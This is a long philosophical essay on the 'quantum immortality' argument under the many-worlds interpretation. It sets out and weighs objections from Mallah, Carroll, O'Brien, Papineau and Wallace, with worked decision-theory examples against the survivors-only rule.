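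This reply treats one continuation as just as good as any amount of continuation. Jacques Mallah's *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* tests that idea with a universe that has no quantum branching but is large enough to contain exact duplicates of the agent on many distant planets. Every duplicate takes a gamble with a 50% chance of death, and half of them die. Each one faced an ordinary risk of death, which the existence of the others did not reduce.

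A defender can answer that a duplicate on another planet, unlike a successor in another branch, doesn't continue the agent's life. Mallah thinks this difference is irrelevant, because he doesn't regard personal identity over time as a fundamental fact. Parfit's followers don't have to agree, since they can require that a successor's memories come from the agent in the right way. But they then have to say that this causal link matters enormously, while the weight of the branches that have it doesn't matter at all. That position is consistent, but Parfit's arguments about identity don't support ignoring the branches' weight.

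Peter Lewis's own reason was that renormalising the probabilities before the event makes survival certain. Papineau calls this premature. An agent's confidence should match the objective probabilities in its own branch when it decides, and at that moment survival has a probability of 50%. Afterwards, the survivor is on a narrower branch and can rightly be certain of having survived. Someone who has won a coin toss can likewise be certain of having won, but had no right to that certainty before the toss.

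O'Brien objects that many worlds contains no objective probabilities for the agent's confidence to match. Every outcome happens, and the theory supplies only weights. Whether the agent should include the fatal branches when turning those weights into expectations is the point in dispute. Papineau would reject this objection, since he argues in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat*, his reply to David Lewis, that many worlds has a coherent account of probability, and a rather better one than orthodox metaphysics has. He also notes in the earlier paper that nobody has justified following chances in a single world either, so a believer in many worlds who takes the weights as a basic guide is no worse off.

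O'Brien is right that Papineau's argument won't persuade someone who doubts that weights are probabilities. But his objection also damages Peter Lewis's argument. If no outcome has a probability before the measurement, then survival doesn't have a probability of 100%, and the agent can't cite the certainty of survival as a reason to ignore the fatal branches.

The remaining argument is that the fatal branches don't exist. A quantum state can be divided into components in countless ways, and most of them don't match anything a person would recognise as a course of events. Some supporters of many minds have suggested that conscious minds pick out the right division. Papineau compares such a mind to a spotlight that lights up part of the future as a definite branch. On this view, a branch may not exist without a mind, so there would be no fatal branches for the agent to leave out. Papineau grants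 that the strategy would follow if this were true.

But Peter Lewis's argument is about theories that don't give minds this role. In many worlds as most physicists now understand it, decoherence separates the branches whether or not anyone observes them. Even if minds were needed, a colleague who watched the agent die would be enough to make the fatal branch real, unless the gamble killed everyone. Papineau remarks that it would be little comfort if the theory gave an agent a reason not to join the cat but no reason to avoid an act that would probably end all conscious life.

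### Half as much life

Mallah's main objection is that the survivors do not benefit from the deaths. They "would have existed anyway", he writes in a blog post, *why quantum immortality is false* (Mallah 2009). Nothing passes into their branches from the others, so an even gamble halves the total amount of the agent's conscious life.

He thinks people miss this because they confuse two quantities. One is the amount of consciousness, which he calls its measure and takes to be proportional to branch weight. The other is what he calls effective probability:

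effective probability of an outcome = (measure of consciousness that sees the outcome) ÷ (total measure of consciousness)

The table applies both to the spin measurement with equal amplitudes, with the total before the measurement set at 1.

| | Measure that sees up | Measure that sees down | Total afterwards | Effective probability of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measurement | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
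| The agent dies if the atom reads down | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

The effective probability of up doubles because the total measure has fallen, though nothing in the up branch is different. In ordinary life the total stays constant, so a branch's measure and its effective probability rise and fall together, and people get used to treating them as one quantity. An agent that looks only at the last column sees a guarantee and misses the loss shown in the column before it.

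Mallah uses a thought experiment to recover the ordinary chance of survival. Bob makes an observation at noon, takes a 50-50 gamble with his life at 12:30 and, in the branches where he survives, makes another observation at one o'clock. If Bob knows only that he is making one of these observations, the probability that it is noon depends on the measure at each time. The measure is 1 at noon and 1/2 at one o'clock, so the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2), or 2/3. We would expect the same result if Bob had a 50% chance of living until one. If his survival were guaranteed in every sense that matters, the two times would be equally likely.

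One reader of the post objected that there was one conscious person before the split and one afterwards, asked which of them had died, and called the number of successors completely irrelevant. Mallah answered that this picture can't be right, because it also has to apply to measurements in which nobody dies. If a branch with half the weight contained as much of the agent as there was before, an ordinary measurement would leave two such branches and double the number of people. Measuring spins would then create people, as having children does, and most of a person's experience would come very late in life, after countless doublings.

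Sean Carroll reaches a similar conclusion in *If You Existed in Multiple Universes*, Literary Hub's extract from his book *Something Deeply Hidden* (2019). He imagines a machine that repeatedly measures the spins of electrons. If every branch counted in full, each measurement would double the total well-being in existence, and switching on the machine would be the best thing anyone had ever done, though it would make no difference to anybody's life. Carroll instead multiplies the well-being in each branch by the branch's weight, which leaves the total unchanged.

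These arguments work against anyone who counts each successor as a whole person and adds them up. The survivors-only rule instead takes an average, which doesn't rise when a person splits into two equally happy successors. It agrees with the standard rule whenever nobody dies, so no example built from harmless measurements can decide between the two rules.

When an agent dies in one branch, the consciousness lost there cannot pass to the survivors in other branches, because after decoherence nothing that happens in one branch affects another. If it could, the total amount of consciousness would stay constant and the survivors-only rule would be correct. Mallah suspects that Tappenden tacitly assumed such a transfer when he argued, against Papineau, that an agent's expectations need not follow branch weights where its life is at risk. A defender of the rule does better to admit that the total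 falls and deny that this matters.

The objection doesn't depend on consciousness coming in amounts proportional to branch weight. Some defenders may also doubt that it does, since survivors can't feel the weight of their branches and their experience is no fainter after ten rounds than before the first. But whatever one thinks about consciousness, the branches in which the agent lives have half the total weight they would otherwise have had, and an agent can care about that directly.

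Mallah also considers a gamble in which the atom's reading still settles the agent's fate, but in the fatal branches the agent dies only after a few minutes. During those minutes, half of the agent's successors, by weight, are dying. Mallah thinks it obvious that accepting this gamble was a bad idea. After the delay, the survivors are physically identical to those of a gamble with immediate death. He concludes that if the final situation is bad in one case, it is bad in the other.

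A defender can say that the delay makes a real difference, because it creates successors who have something to lose. O'Brien restricts his defence to cases in which no time passes between the branching and the agent's awareness of its fate. That keeps the position consistent, but it has the strange result that one more second of life can halve a gamble's score. Suppose an even gamble has no prize, and ordinary life is worth 50 and death 0, as before. If the agent has no successor in the fatal branches, the survivors-only score is (0.5 × 50) ÷ 0.5 = 50, the same as for not gambling. If the agent instead lives for one more second in the fatal branches, worth almost nothing either way, it has successors in every branch, so the weight to divide by is 1 and the score drops to about 25.

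Delaying death by one second halves the act's value under the survivors-only rule, while the standard rule gives 25 in both cases. The defender could avoid this change by also leaving out the branches where death is delayed, but the rule would then ignore living successors, and it was adopted because successors are what count.

### Wanting a future now

Carroll objects to the strategy without relying on amounts of consciousness. He asks whether people in a single world would mind an instant death they never saw coming. Most would, even apart from the effect on others. The reasoning behind the strategy implies that they shouldn't, since they wouldn't be around to be upset. Carroll thinks the mistake is to consider the time after death instead of the présent. The agent is alive now, and much of what it cares about concerns the rest of its life, so it can object now to losing that.

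The defender can agree that the agent wants a future and add that, under the many-worlds interpretation, it is certain to have one. This answer is enough for an agent that only wants its life to continue in at least one branch. Carroll wants a long and happy life for all the future versions of himself, and for an agent like him a single surviving branch is a very poor result. Wanting a future is compatible with either wish, but the second is much closer to how people think about ordinary risks. A parent who hopes that their children will grow up safely would not be satisfied if only one of them did.

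Carroll adds that people on different branches are separate people, like identical twins, so one successor's good fortune doesn't make up for another's loss. In his example, a philanthropist offers an experimenter a bet on the measurement of an electron's spin, with up and down equally likely. The experimenter gets a million dollars if the spin is up and pays one dollar if it is down. The experimenter would be wise to accept before the measurement. But if the philanthropist arrives only after the experimenter has seen spin down, and explains that the version on the other branch is getting a million, the experimenter has no reason to pay the dollar.

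The example rules out the consolation that an agent is fine because another version of it is doing well. But the separateness of successors doesn't rule out every gamble in which one of them does badly, because Carroll lets the agent trade one successor's small loss for another's large gain, according to the weights, before the measurement. A defender will also say that an immediate death leaves no successor in the fatal branch who needs compensating. The objection to the strategy depends on what the agent wants before the branching, when it can still affect all of its futures.

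### Two questions about the future

O'Brien thinks the two sides are often answering different questions. One is "What should I expect to happen?", and the Born rule gives the probabilities for deaths as it does for everything else. The other is "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" He reads this as a conditional question about what the agent's successors should expect to experience, given that the agent will have successors. The fatal branches are irrelevant to that question, so leaving them out doesn't amend the Born rule or require any strange metaphysics.

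He compares it to asking what sort of home a person could provide if they had a child. Having a child might change where they live and how much they earn. Their address and income in the futures without a child don't affect the answer.

This describes the question correctly, but the agent goes wrong in using the answer to decide whether to take the risk. A couple who long for a child will want to know what home they could offer, but they will also care how likely they are to have the child. They would see harm in a plan that made the home slightly nicer but a child a million times less likely. From the answer to the conditional question, they can learn how good one kind of future would be, but not how much they should want it to come about.

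O'Brien claims only that no neutral fact determines which question a rational agent must care about, not that the question settles the choice by itself. A critic who wants to show that the survivors-only agent is irrational has two options, and O'Brien thinks both have drawbacks. The critic can say that each person was on one particular branch all along, as in the shared-history account, so survival was uncertain beforehand, or that there are objective facts about what a rational agent must value. Neither option suits the people O'Brien has in mind, including Carroll and Wallace, who like many worlds because it explains a great deal with little more than the quantum state.

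A critic can also reject both options. Carroll can refuse the gamble without proving that rationality requires everyone to care about all their futures. He can say that he cares about all of his, and expect most people to find on reflection that they care about all of theirs. O'Brien recognises this position and responds with a claim about what people would come to value.

His argument also weakens the sceptics' claim, in the lottery story, that believers in many worlds are inconsistent if they don't try the scheme. If no fact requires an agent to care about every branch, then no fact requires it to care only about the branches where it survives, and a believer who refuses has made no mistake. The strategy would then appeal only to an agent that already cares about just those branches.

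### The opinion of those who remain

O'Brien tells a story about vacuum decay to find out what people would come to value. Physicists have considered that empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a bubble of lower-energy space could form at random, expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning.

In the story, forty years from now a new kind of fusion reactor supplies almost all of humanity's energy. Twenty years after that, physicists complete a theory that has passed every test, and find that it predicts the reactors should produce such bubbles so often that everyone should expect to die within five minutes. Yet the reactors have been running for over twenty years. After much debate, scientists conclude that many worlds is true and that they are in one of the rare branches where no bubble has formed.

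Those who think like Carroll are horrified at first and want the reactors stopped. But an abrupt shutdown would bring economic collapse, famine and war, while a gradual one seems absurd if the danger is so immediate. Nobody can agree. Meanwhile life goes on as normal, and the horror fades. A new generation grows up believing that people should always expect to find themselves alive. O'Brien writes that the survivors-only attitude prevails "not by having a better argument, but for economic, social and psychological reasons".

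O'Brien appeals to the principle that a rational agent's preferences should be consistent over time. If people who start with Carroll's attitude would abandon it after long experience, while those who start with the survivors-only attitude would keep it, he thinks this is a reason to prefer the survivors-only attitude.

Only the surviving successors can hold this opinion, and they make up a tiny share of the original population. O'Brien gives no exact rate, but if half the weight were lost every five minutes, it would halve about 2.1 million times in twenty years. The weight of the surviving branches would then be a decimal point followed by more than 600,000 zeros before the first nonzero digit. O'Brien acknowledges that the vast majority of successors are dead and have no preferences, and that this makes it unclear how the principle of consistency applies.

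Nothing in the survivors' experience bears on whether the risk was worth taking, so their opinion is uninformative. They have seen only branches in which no bubble formed, where daily life is just what it would be if the theory were wrong and the reactors were perfectly safe. They know no more about the fatal branches than anyone does today. O'Brien suggests that people who have never lived through such a risk may be the ones with too little experience to judge, but the survivors' extra experience is only of ordinary life.

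The survivors' calm doesn't depend on many worlds either. In a single world, people who survived twenty years of the same danger by an incredible fluke would also stop being afraid, for the same psychological reasons. O'Brien rejected the argument that only experiences have value because it would apply equally in a single world, and his appeal to the survivors' attitude is open to the same objection.

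People can also lose their fear of a danger without ceasing to care about it. Those who live near a volcano don't spend their days in terror, but they would still pay to make it safe. Carroll said only that an agent may object to having its future cut off, and someone can keep objecting to that without feeling dread. Some of O'Brien's characters still think the reactors should go, but lose the argument because shutting them down is so costly. O'Brien accepts that the rest may be subject to normalcy bias, the tendency to assume that things will carry on as usual, but he prefers to treat their attitude as evidence of what they really value. We can't tell from the story which explanation is right. At most, it is a prediction of how people would adapt to a risk they could not easily escape, which is a poor guide to whether they should have accepted it when they had a choice.

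The journal *Synthese* has accepted O'Brien's paper, whose latest preprint dates from October 2025. The philosophers he criticises do not appear to have published a reply.

### An error or a difference in values?

Many people who find the strategy attractive wrongly think that the survivors are better off because the agent dies in other branches, that the agent's life as a whole continues undiminished, or that physics leaves a believer in many worlds no choice. Mallah's distinction between measure and effective probability is the best remedy for these beliefs. But he also says that "there is no such thing as a correct or incorrect utility function". If an agent understands him completely and still cares only about how well its survivors do on average, it has values he doesn't share, but he can't point to a fact it has missed.

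He proposes testing whether someone really has such values by asking if they would want to relive exactly the same moments to extend their life. A person who says yes must want a greater quantity of conscious life, since the repeated moments would contain nothing new. The test is imperfect, because a person could value a longer life without caring about the weight of the branches it occupies. Still, it focuses on what the agent wants, which is what remains in dispute once the errors are corrected.

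Papineau gives a reason to distrust the unusual preference. People's inclinations about risk presumably evolved because they served their ancestors' interests, and he thinks a theory is less credible if it implies that quite different inclinations would have served those interests much better. O'Brien sees no reason to expect that a discovery as radical as many worlds would leave ordinary choices unchanged. Creatures that ignored danger would have left descendants only in branches with very little total weight, which explains why almost all living creatures avoid danger. But explaining why people care about something doesn't prove that they ought to, so facts about evolution can't settle the disagreement.

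In practice, few agents could follow the survivors-only rule even if they accepted it, because few care only about their own experiences. O'Brien's amended version still gives full weight to everything else an agent cares about. In every branch, a parent wants their children looked after and a researcher wants their work finished. Papineau's gardener wants the garden to flourish whether or not anyone sees it. In the branches where the agent dies, the children have lost a parent, the work has lost the person doing it, and nobody is tending the garden.

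## Does the theory of rational choice exclude the rule?

Decision theory allows unusual preferences. *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* (Wallace, 2002) explains that the theory concerns the structure of an agent's preferences and leaves most of their content open. An agent may prefer tea to coffee or coffee to tea. It is irrational only if its preferences are inconsistent, for example if it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea.

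The survivors-only rule passes this test because it ranks acts by a single number, and a numerical ranking can't be circular. But whatever value the agent places on death, the rule fails three other requirements that most decision theorists accept.

### Refusing a rescue

Suppose a gamble gives the agent a life worth 100 in half the branches by weight and kills it in the other half. The survivors-only score is (0.5 × 100) ÷ 0.5 = 100. Someone now offers to save the agent in the fatal branches, where it would live a life worth 60, which is better than the ordinary life worth 50 in the earlier examples. Nothing changes in the other branches.

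With the rescue, the agent survives in every branch, and the score is (0.5 × 100) + (0.5 × 60) = 80. Without the rescue, the score is 100 because only the surviving branch counts, so an agent that follows the rule turns the rescue down. Under the standard rule, with death at 0, the rescue raises the score from 50 to 80.

The rule violates dominance, which requires an agent to prefer one act to another if it turns out at least as well in every branch and better in some. A follower of the rule might deny that the rescue makes any branch better, since the rule gives death no value to compare with 60. But the agent presumably has a view about a simpler choice, between a good life in every branch and death in every branch. If it prefers the good life, it violates dominance when it refuses the rescue. If it has no preference, its rule gives no guidance even on this simple choice.

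Average utilitarianism has the same problem. On that view, adding a person with a good life makes a population worse if that life is below the average. Parfit pointed out the odd consequence that whether a couple should have a child would depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their lives count in the average too. Under the survivors-only rule, an agent's choice about one branch similarly depends on how good its life is in the others. The agent accepts the rescue if its life in the other branches is worth 50, because the score rises from 50 to 55, but refuses the same rescue if that life is worth 100.

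An average utilitarian can at least say that someone who is never born loses nothing, but the agent who refuses the rescue already exists and gives up the rest of its own life.

### A preference that depends on other branches

The second requirement is independence. If an agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer, say, a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, provided that what happens in the other 90% of cases is the same either way.

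Offered the original gamble or a certain life worth 60, the survivors-only agent takes the gamble, by 100 to 60. Now suppose a preliminary measurement comes first. In 90% of the branches by weight, the agent gets a life worth 10 and has nothing to choose. In the remaining 10%, it gets whichever option it picked in advance. The scores are:

picking the gamble: ((0.05 × 100) + (0.9 × 10)) ÷ 0.95 = 14.74

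picking the certain life: (0.1 × 60) + (0.9 × 10) = 15

The agent now picks the certain life, although the added 90% is identical on both sides. When the gamble stands alone, all its surviving branches are worth 100, so the average is 100. In the larger set-up, the branches worth 100 have about 5.3% of the surviving weight, while the certain life would have 10%. The deaths now count against the gamble because they give the dull branches a larger share of the average.

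If the life in the other 90% were worth 20 instead of 10, the agent would switch back to the gamble, which would score 24.21 against 24 for the certain life. So its choice depends on how pleasant its life is in branches that the choice doesn't affect. The standard rule favours the certain life in every case, by 60 to 50 when the choice is considered alone and by 15 to 14 in the original larger set-up.

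The reversal also depends on the kind of chance behind the 10%. If it reflects the agent's ignorance of a settled fact, such as what is in a sealed envelope, the agent can calculate a survivors-only score for each possibility and average the results. The gamble then scores higher, 19 to 15. A follower of the rule would therefore have to know whether a coin toss is quantum or merely unpredictable before deciding how to bet.

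Breaking independence isn't unusual. The economist Maurice Allais showed in the 1950s that sensible people do it in choices about money, and Chew Soo Hong later developed weighted utility theory to accommodate such choices. Chew's formula multiplies each outcome's probability by a weight for its importance, then divides by the sum of these products. The formula becomes the survivors-only rule if every outcome the agent survives has a weight of one and death has a weight of zero. But the formula respects dominance only when the weights stay within certain limits, and the rescue shows that a zero for death falls outside them.

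Many worlds gives another reason to doubt the axiom of independence. In *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that independence is plausible because only one of the possible worlds is actual, so what an agent wants in one has no reason to depend on what happens in another. This reasoning fails if the agent is uncertain only about where it is, because the other places are real too.

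Dai imagines that someone copies an agent while it sleeps. The original and the copy wake in identical rooms, and each can press a button for vaccine A, a button for vaccine B, or a third button that gives A to the original and B to the copy. The agent wants at least one of them to receive a vaccine that works. It should press the third button. Whether A or B is better for one of them depends on which vaccine the other gets.

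If branches are like Dai's rooms, an agent in many worlds may have good reasons to break independence. But Dai's agent has a purpose that explains why the two vaccinations are connected, and it is much harder to find one that explains why a dull life in some branches should make a risk of death in others less attractive. A wish for at least one surviving successor doesn't explain it, because the agent has one whichever option it picks. A wish for the highest average would explain it, but that wish just restates the rule.

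### A plan the agent will not keep

Suppose the agent can wait until after the preliminary measurement to choose. Before the measurement, it plans to take the certain life, which it prefers by 15 to 14.74. If it then finds itself in the 10% of branches where the choice comes up, the other 90% are no longer among the possible outcomes of its choice. It now compares 100 for the gamble with 60 for the certain life, so it drops its plan and takes the gamble.

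Because the agent can foresee this, it would give up as much as 0.26 in every branch before the measurement to bind itself to the certain life. The successor who then faced the choice would give up as much as 40 to be released from that commitment. An agent following the standard rule would do neither, because it prefers the certain life at both times.

A commenter on Dai's post suggests that an agent should choose a whole strategy once and treat each later action as part of it. An agent that stuck to its plan in this way would take the certain life when the time came and would not need to bind itself.

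But the agent would have to go on averaging over branches that it left long ago, so today's choice could depend on how its life turned out in branches that split off in its childhood. In the example, the certain life is better than the gamble only if the agent's life in the other branches is worth less than about 15.6, and decoherence makes it impossible in practice for the agent to find out what that life is worth.

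The survivors-only agent adopted the rule because it thought that only the futures in which it can find itself matter to it. If it sticks to its plan, its choice depends on branches in which it can never find itself again, which also undermines that reason.

### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

Deutsch and Wallace have argued that requirements like these also determine how much each branch should count. They conclude that a rational agent who believes in many worlds and knows the quantum state will choose as if the probability of each branch were its weight. Deutsch published the first version of the argument in 1999, and *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* contains Wallace's first fully rigorous version.

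The simplest case has two results, + and −, with equal amplitudes. Act A pays the agent a reward if the result is +, and act B pays the same reward if it is −:

A: (1/√2)|+⟩ ⊗ |reward⟩ + (1/√2)|−⟩ ⊗ |no reward⟩

B: (1/√2)|+⟩ ⊗ |no reward⟩ + (1/√2)|−⟩ ⊗ |reward⟩

The agent cares about the reward and not the sign, so it doesn't mind if someone then erases every record of the sign. After the erasure, A and B lead to the same quantum state, with a reward in one branch of weight 1/2 and no reward in another. An agent that knows this has no reason to prefer A to B, so it must give + and − the same importance.

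The same reasoning would not work for a die in a single deterministic world. Only one face comes up, so something about the throw must favour that face, and an agent that knew every fact would know which one. On the many-worlds view, both results of a quantum measurement occur, so nothing has to break the symmetry between them.

Now suppose the branch with the reward has weight 2/3 and the branch without it has weight 1/3:

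√(2/3)|reward⟩ + √(1/3)|no reward⟩

In the reward branch, someone measures an unrelated spin with equal amplitudes for up and down. The agent has no interest in the result, but the branch has split in two:

√(1/3)|reward, up⟩ + √(1/3)|reward, down⟩ + √(1/3)|no reward⟩

There are now three branches of equal weight, and by the symmetry argument each is equally important. Two of them contain the reward, so the agent should act as if the reward had a probability of 2/3. Similar splits work for any fractions, and a continuity assumption covers the remaining cases. The rule uses squared amplitudes because splitting a branch preserves their sum, as when 2/3 becomes 1/3 and 1/3.

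The proof needs ten axioms. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), by Mallah, divides them into four about which acts are available, two general principles of rationality and four that are specific to many worlds. The ones that matter most here are:

- **Erasure.** The agent can wipe out records of facts that it doesn't care about.
- **State supervenience.** Its preferences between acts depend only on the physical states that the acts produce.
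- **Branching indifference.** It doesn't mind if a branch splits, provided that it gets the same reward in every part.
- **Diachronic consistency.** If its successors in every branch would find one continuation at least as good as another, it should find it at least as good beforehand.

Mallah comments that Wallace has proved only that his assumptions imply the Born rule, which leaves open whether to accept them. The logic has held up well. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (Mandolesi, 2015) examined the derivation and suggested some corrections, but found that earlier critics had disputed the axioms or the meaning of the result, not the proof.

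### Which axiom the rule breaks

When no branch is fatal, the survivors-only rule gives the same scores as the standard rule, so an agent who follows it can accept every step above. Most of the axioms also hold when death is a possible outcome. The score depends only on the final branches and their weights, as state supervenience requires. Splitting a surviving branch doesn't change its total weight, and fatal branches aren't counted, so neither kind of split changes the score. The symmetry argument also holds, because an agent that lives on + and dies on − has the same score as one that lives on − and dies on +.

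The rule violates diachronic consistency. After the preliminary measurement in the example, the agent's successors in 90% of the branches have nothing to choose, and the successor in the remaining 10% prefers the gamble. Every successor therefore finds the gamble at least as good as the certain life, but the agent prefers the certain life beforehand. The preference reversal and the abandoned plan both reflect the violation of this axiom.

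The rule also gives no score to acts that leave no survivors, but Wallace's agent must be able to rank every act.

The earlier proof in *Quantum Probability from Subjective Likelihood* starts from weaker axioms about which outcomes are more likely than others, and the problem appears in a different place. Under one of these axioms, also called dominance, adding possibilities to an event never makes it less likely, and makes it more likely unless those possibilities are certain not to happen. A survivors-only agent can accept this by treating its own death as certain not to happen.

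The agent has to reject a different assumption, called equivalence, under which outcomes of equal weight are equally likely. When survival and death have equal weight, the agent gives survival a likelihood of 1 and death a likelihood of 0. Equivalence is stated in terms of weights, so critics could say that it assumes what the proof is supposed to show. In the 2009 version, Wallace derives equivalence from the other axioms, so an agent that rejected it in the earlier proof must now reject one of those axioms.

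Mandolesi's 2018 sequel describes a possible fault in Wallace's argument. Wallace explains why an agent's preferences should stay the same over time, but not why its preferences in one branch can't take account of what it knows about other branches. A survivors-only agent that sticks to its plan does take account of other branches. Whether decision theory excludes the rule therefore depends on whether an agent with many real futures has to judge each of them separately.

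### Weights as degrees of care

The axioms are harder to justify if the agent isn't uncertain about anything, as in Greaves's proposal that weights are degrees of care. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, she argues that an agent who will branch has the same reasons to care about all of its futures as an ordinary agent has to care about its one future. Decision theory then uses degrees of care in place of probabilities.

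This reading weakens another assumption of Deutsch's original proof, that an agent doesn't mind how an experimenter measures a quantity so long as the state being measured and the rewards for each result are the same. Wallace named this assumption measurement neutrality. Greaves thinks it may be defensible for an agent that is uncertain which result it will see, but that the prospects for defending it look bleak for an agent distributing its care among branches. She therefore accepts the Born rule as close to a basic principle of rational action. In her view, the theorem shows that accepting the rule is coherent, but it can't be expected to persuade someone who rejects the rule, as the survivors-only agent does.

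In *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, Baker (2006) describes a difficulty that quantum suicide creates for Greaves's account. If weights measure how much an agent cares about its successors, then in an even gamble with its life those weights add up to only 1/2, because the agent has no successors in the branches where it dies. Baker concludes that the agent must care about branches, whether or not it is alive in them.

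On Baker's account, the fatal branch keeps its weight of 1/2, and the agent has to put some value on it. He acknowledges that someone who thinks only experiences can have value for an agent can't describe the branch this way, and he suspects that such a person can't accept many worlds at all. An agent that counts only the branches in which it survives could answer that renormalising also makes the weights add up to 1. Baker offers an attractive way to avoid renormalising, but he doesn't prove that the agent must take it.

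Baker's main complaint is that the proof assumes its own conclusion. It requires separate branches, which arise through decoherence, but proofs of decoherence use the Born rule, for example to dismiss interference of very small amplitude as negligible. Even if Baker is right, this wouldn't help the survivors-only rule, which also depends on separate branches with weights.

### What else could an agent care about?

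Wallace remarked in 2002 that if an agent is certain what every act will lead to, decision theory does little more than rule out circular preferences. This point is central to the philosopher Huw Price's objection in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*. In many worlds, an agent that knows the physics is certain which complete quantum state, with all its branches, each act will produce. It can rank those states however it likes. Ranking them by their weighted sums is one option, but Price sees no way for rationality alone to require it.

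Price compares the agent to someone responsible for a group. A parent can leave $1,000 to each of seven children, or $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. The second will leaves six children better off and none worse off, so by dominance the parent should prefer it. But many people would think it worse because it is unfair. An agent with many successors might likewise care about fairness among them, or might refuse to let any fall below some minimum. Price also mentions trading "quantity" for "quality", and gives quantum suicide as the example.

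The parent in this story shows that a reasonable person can violate dominance, but the parent's reason, fairness, doesn't apply to the refused rescue. Fairness is a relation between the children, all of whom are alive to receive something under either will. Refusing the rescue doesn't share anything more equally, because the successor who would have had the worse life never exists. An agent that set a minimum for its successors would also have good reason to reject the strategy altogether.

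More fundamentally, Price asks why a branch's weight should matter at all. If there is only one world, people give little thought to an unlikely harm because they are confident that it will never happen. But in many worlds, a harm in a branch of tiny weight does happen, and Price can't see why the low weight should make it matter less.

Someone who accepts this challenge can't adopt the survivors-only rule instead, because that rule also uses weights. If the agent lives a good life in nine-tenths of the surviving weight and a bad one in the rest, the rule counts the good life nine times as much as the bad one. Its followers need to explain why weight matters when comparing two branches where the agent lives, but not when comparing a branch where it lives with one where it dies. Price's argument allows an agent to have such preferences, but it isn't a reason to have them.

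Tim Maudlin's objection, as O'Brien reports it, also concerns preferences about several branches at once. A student wants to study both physics and history full-time, and decides between them with a quantum coin so that each happens in some branch. Maudlin thinks Wallace's axioms misdescribe how such a student should reason. O'Brien doubts that a student eager for both subjects would be satisfied, because each successor studies only one. A wish about one's branches as a whole can still be reasonable, as Dai's vaccine case shows, but Maudlin's student may not be the best example.

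Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, argues against state supervenience. She imagines an agent, Cyra, who doesn't know how likely a coin is to land heads. Cyra will bet on heads if she has seen 900 heads in 1,000 tosses, and on tails if she has seen 900 tails. The coin and the way of tossing it are the same in both cases, but neither bet is irrational, because her evidence is different.

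An agent in many worlds who hasn't yet learned how to weigh branches may be in a similar position. Its past results could favour one way of weighing them over another, even when the acts on offer would lead to the same final states. Jansson accepts that state supervenience is plausible if the agent already knows the right weights, but Wallace can't assume those weights because they are what he wants to prove. The survivors-only rule satisfies state supervenience, so this objection weakens the theorem without supporting the rule.

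These disputes remain open. *Decoherence, Branching, and the Born Rule* (2023) lists criticisms by Greaves, Baker, Adrian Kent and others without trying to resolve them, and extends Deutsch's proof to a more general kind of quantum state.

### Does the proof begin too late?

In *The Emergent Multiverse* (2012), Wallace calls quantum immortality "sensationalism" and the opposing view "deflationism". According to O'Brien, Wallace prefers deflationism but doesn't claim to have a decisive argument for it. He endorses Papineau's reply to Peter Lewis and adds a version of the point that the same reasoning would apply in a single world. O'Brien answers this point the same way he answers Papineau.

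O'Brien explains Wallace's admission by what his theorem about rational choice in many worlds takes for granted. Wallace starts with a set of possible rewards and derives how a rational agent should choose between ways of distributing them over branches. The survivors-only agent denies that being dead belongs in that set when only its own experience is at stake. The proof therefore "begins too late to adjudicate this fundamental conflict of values".

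This is right about the value of death, which the axioms don't determine. But they still restrict how an agent chooses between acts that might lead to death. An agent that satisfies all the axioms gives death some fixed value. The survivors-only agent doesn't, and it breaks diachronic consistency even if death is missing from the list of rewards, since none of its scores in the example used a value for death.

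O'Brien objects that a critic would need an extra axiom about what to value, but the example relies only on diachronic consistency, which is already one of Wallace's axioms.

His doubt about how to apply that axiom, given that dead successors have no preferences, doesn't affect the example either. The agent is still alive in every branch when its preference changes, because the deaths come only after the choice.

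O'Brien himself appeals to consistency over time in his argument from the fusion reactor story. If such consistency is a reason to adopt an attitude, it is also a reason to reject a rule whose followers make plans they know they will abandon. He could withdraw the appeal and say that an agent with many futures doesn't have to be consistent over time. But an agent who follows the rule would still refuse to be rescued, and that case involves only one choice and no plan.

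## Would the strategy reach its goal if the rule were accepted?

An agent that follows the survivors-only rule scores the scheme in the base example at 100 and ordinary life at 50. The score of 100 holds only if the agent has reached its goal in every branch where it survives, it survives in at least one branch, and many worlds is true. If any of these conditions is doubtful, the scheme can score below ordinary life under the agent's own rule.

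Tegmark cautioned in a note on his website, which Bruce quotes, that his argument applies only when three conditions hold. The source of chance must be quantum, so that the agent really enters a superposition of alive and dead. The agent must have no time to become aware of the result. Death must be virtually certain if the result is unfavourable. Tegmark added that most accidents and common causes of death clearly don't satisfy all three.

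### Surviving without the goal

Let p be the probability that the agent reaches its goal, and let e be the probability that it survives if it doesn't. The agent then survives with the goal in branches of weight p and without it in branches of weight (1 − p)e. The rule discards everything else:

share of the surviving weight that has the goal = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)e)

If p is one in a million and e is one in a thousand, the share is about 0.1%. Nearly all the survivors have missed the goal. Suppose that their lives are worth 10, compared with 50 for an ordinary life. The scheme then scores:

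(0.001 × 100) + (0.999 × 10) = 10.1, approximately

Declining still scores 50. In the ideal case, the odds against the goal didn't matter, because p cancelled out. Here p doesn't cancel, so the strategy does worse for rarer goals, which are the ones where it seemed to offer the most. If the goal has a probability of one in a billion, the agent reaches it in only about a millionth of the surviving weight, and the score is barely above 10.

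This result depends on the other survivors being worse off than before. If they went back to ordinary life, the scheme would score 50.05, a trivial gain over declining. But even a slight harm that lowered the value of their lives below about 49.95 would make the scheme worse than declining.

The probability e also has to include mistakes about the goal, because the agent's survival can depend only on a sign that it has reached the goal, and that sign can be wrong. If the sign wrongly indicates success once in a thousand times and the chance of reaching the goal is one in a million, almost every survivor will have failed to reach it.

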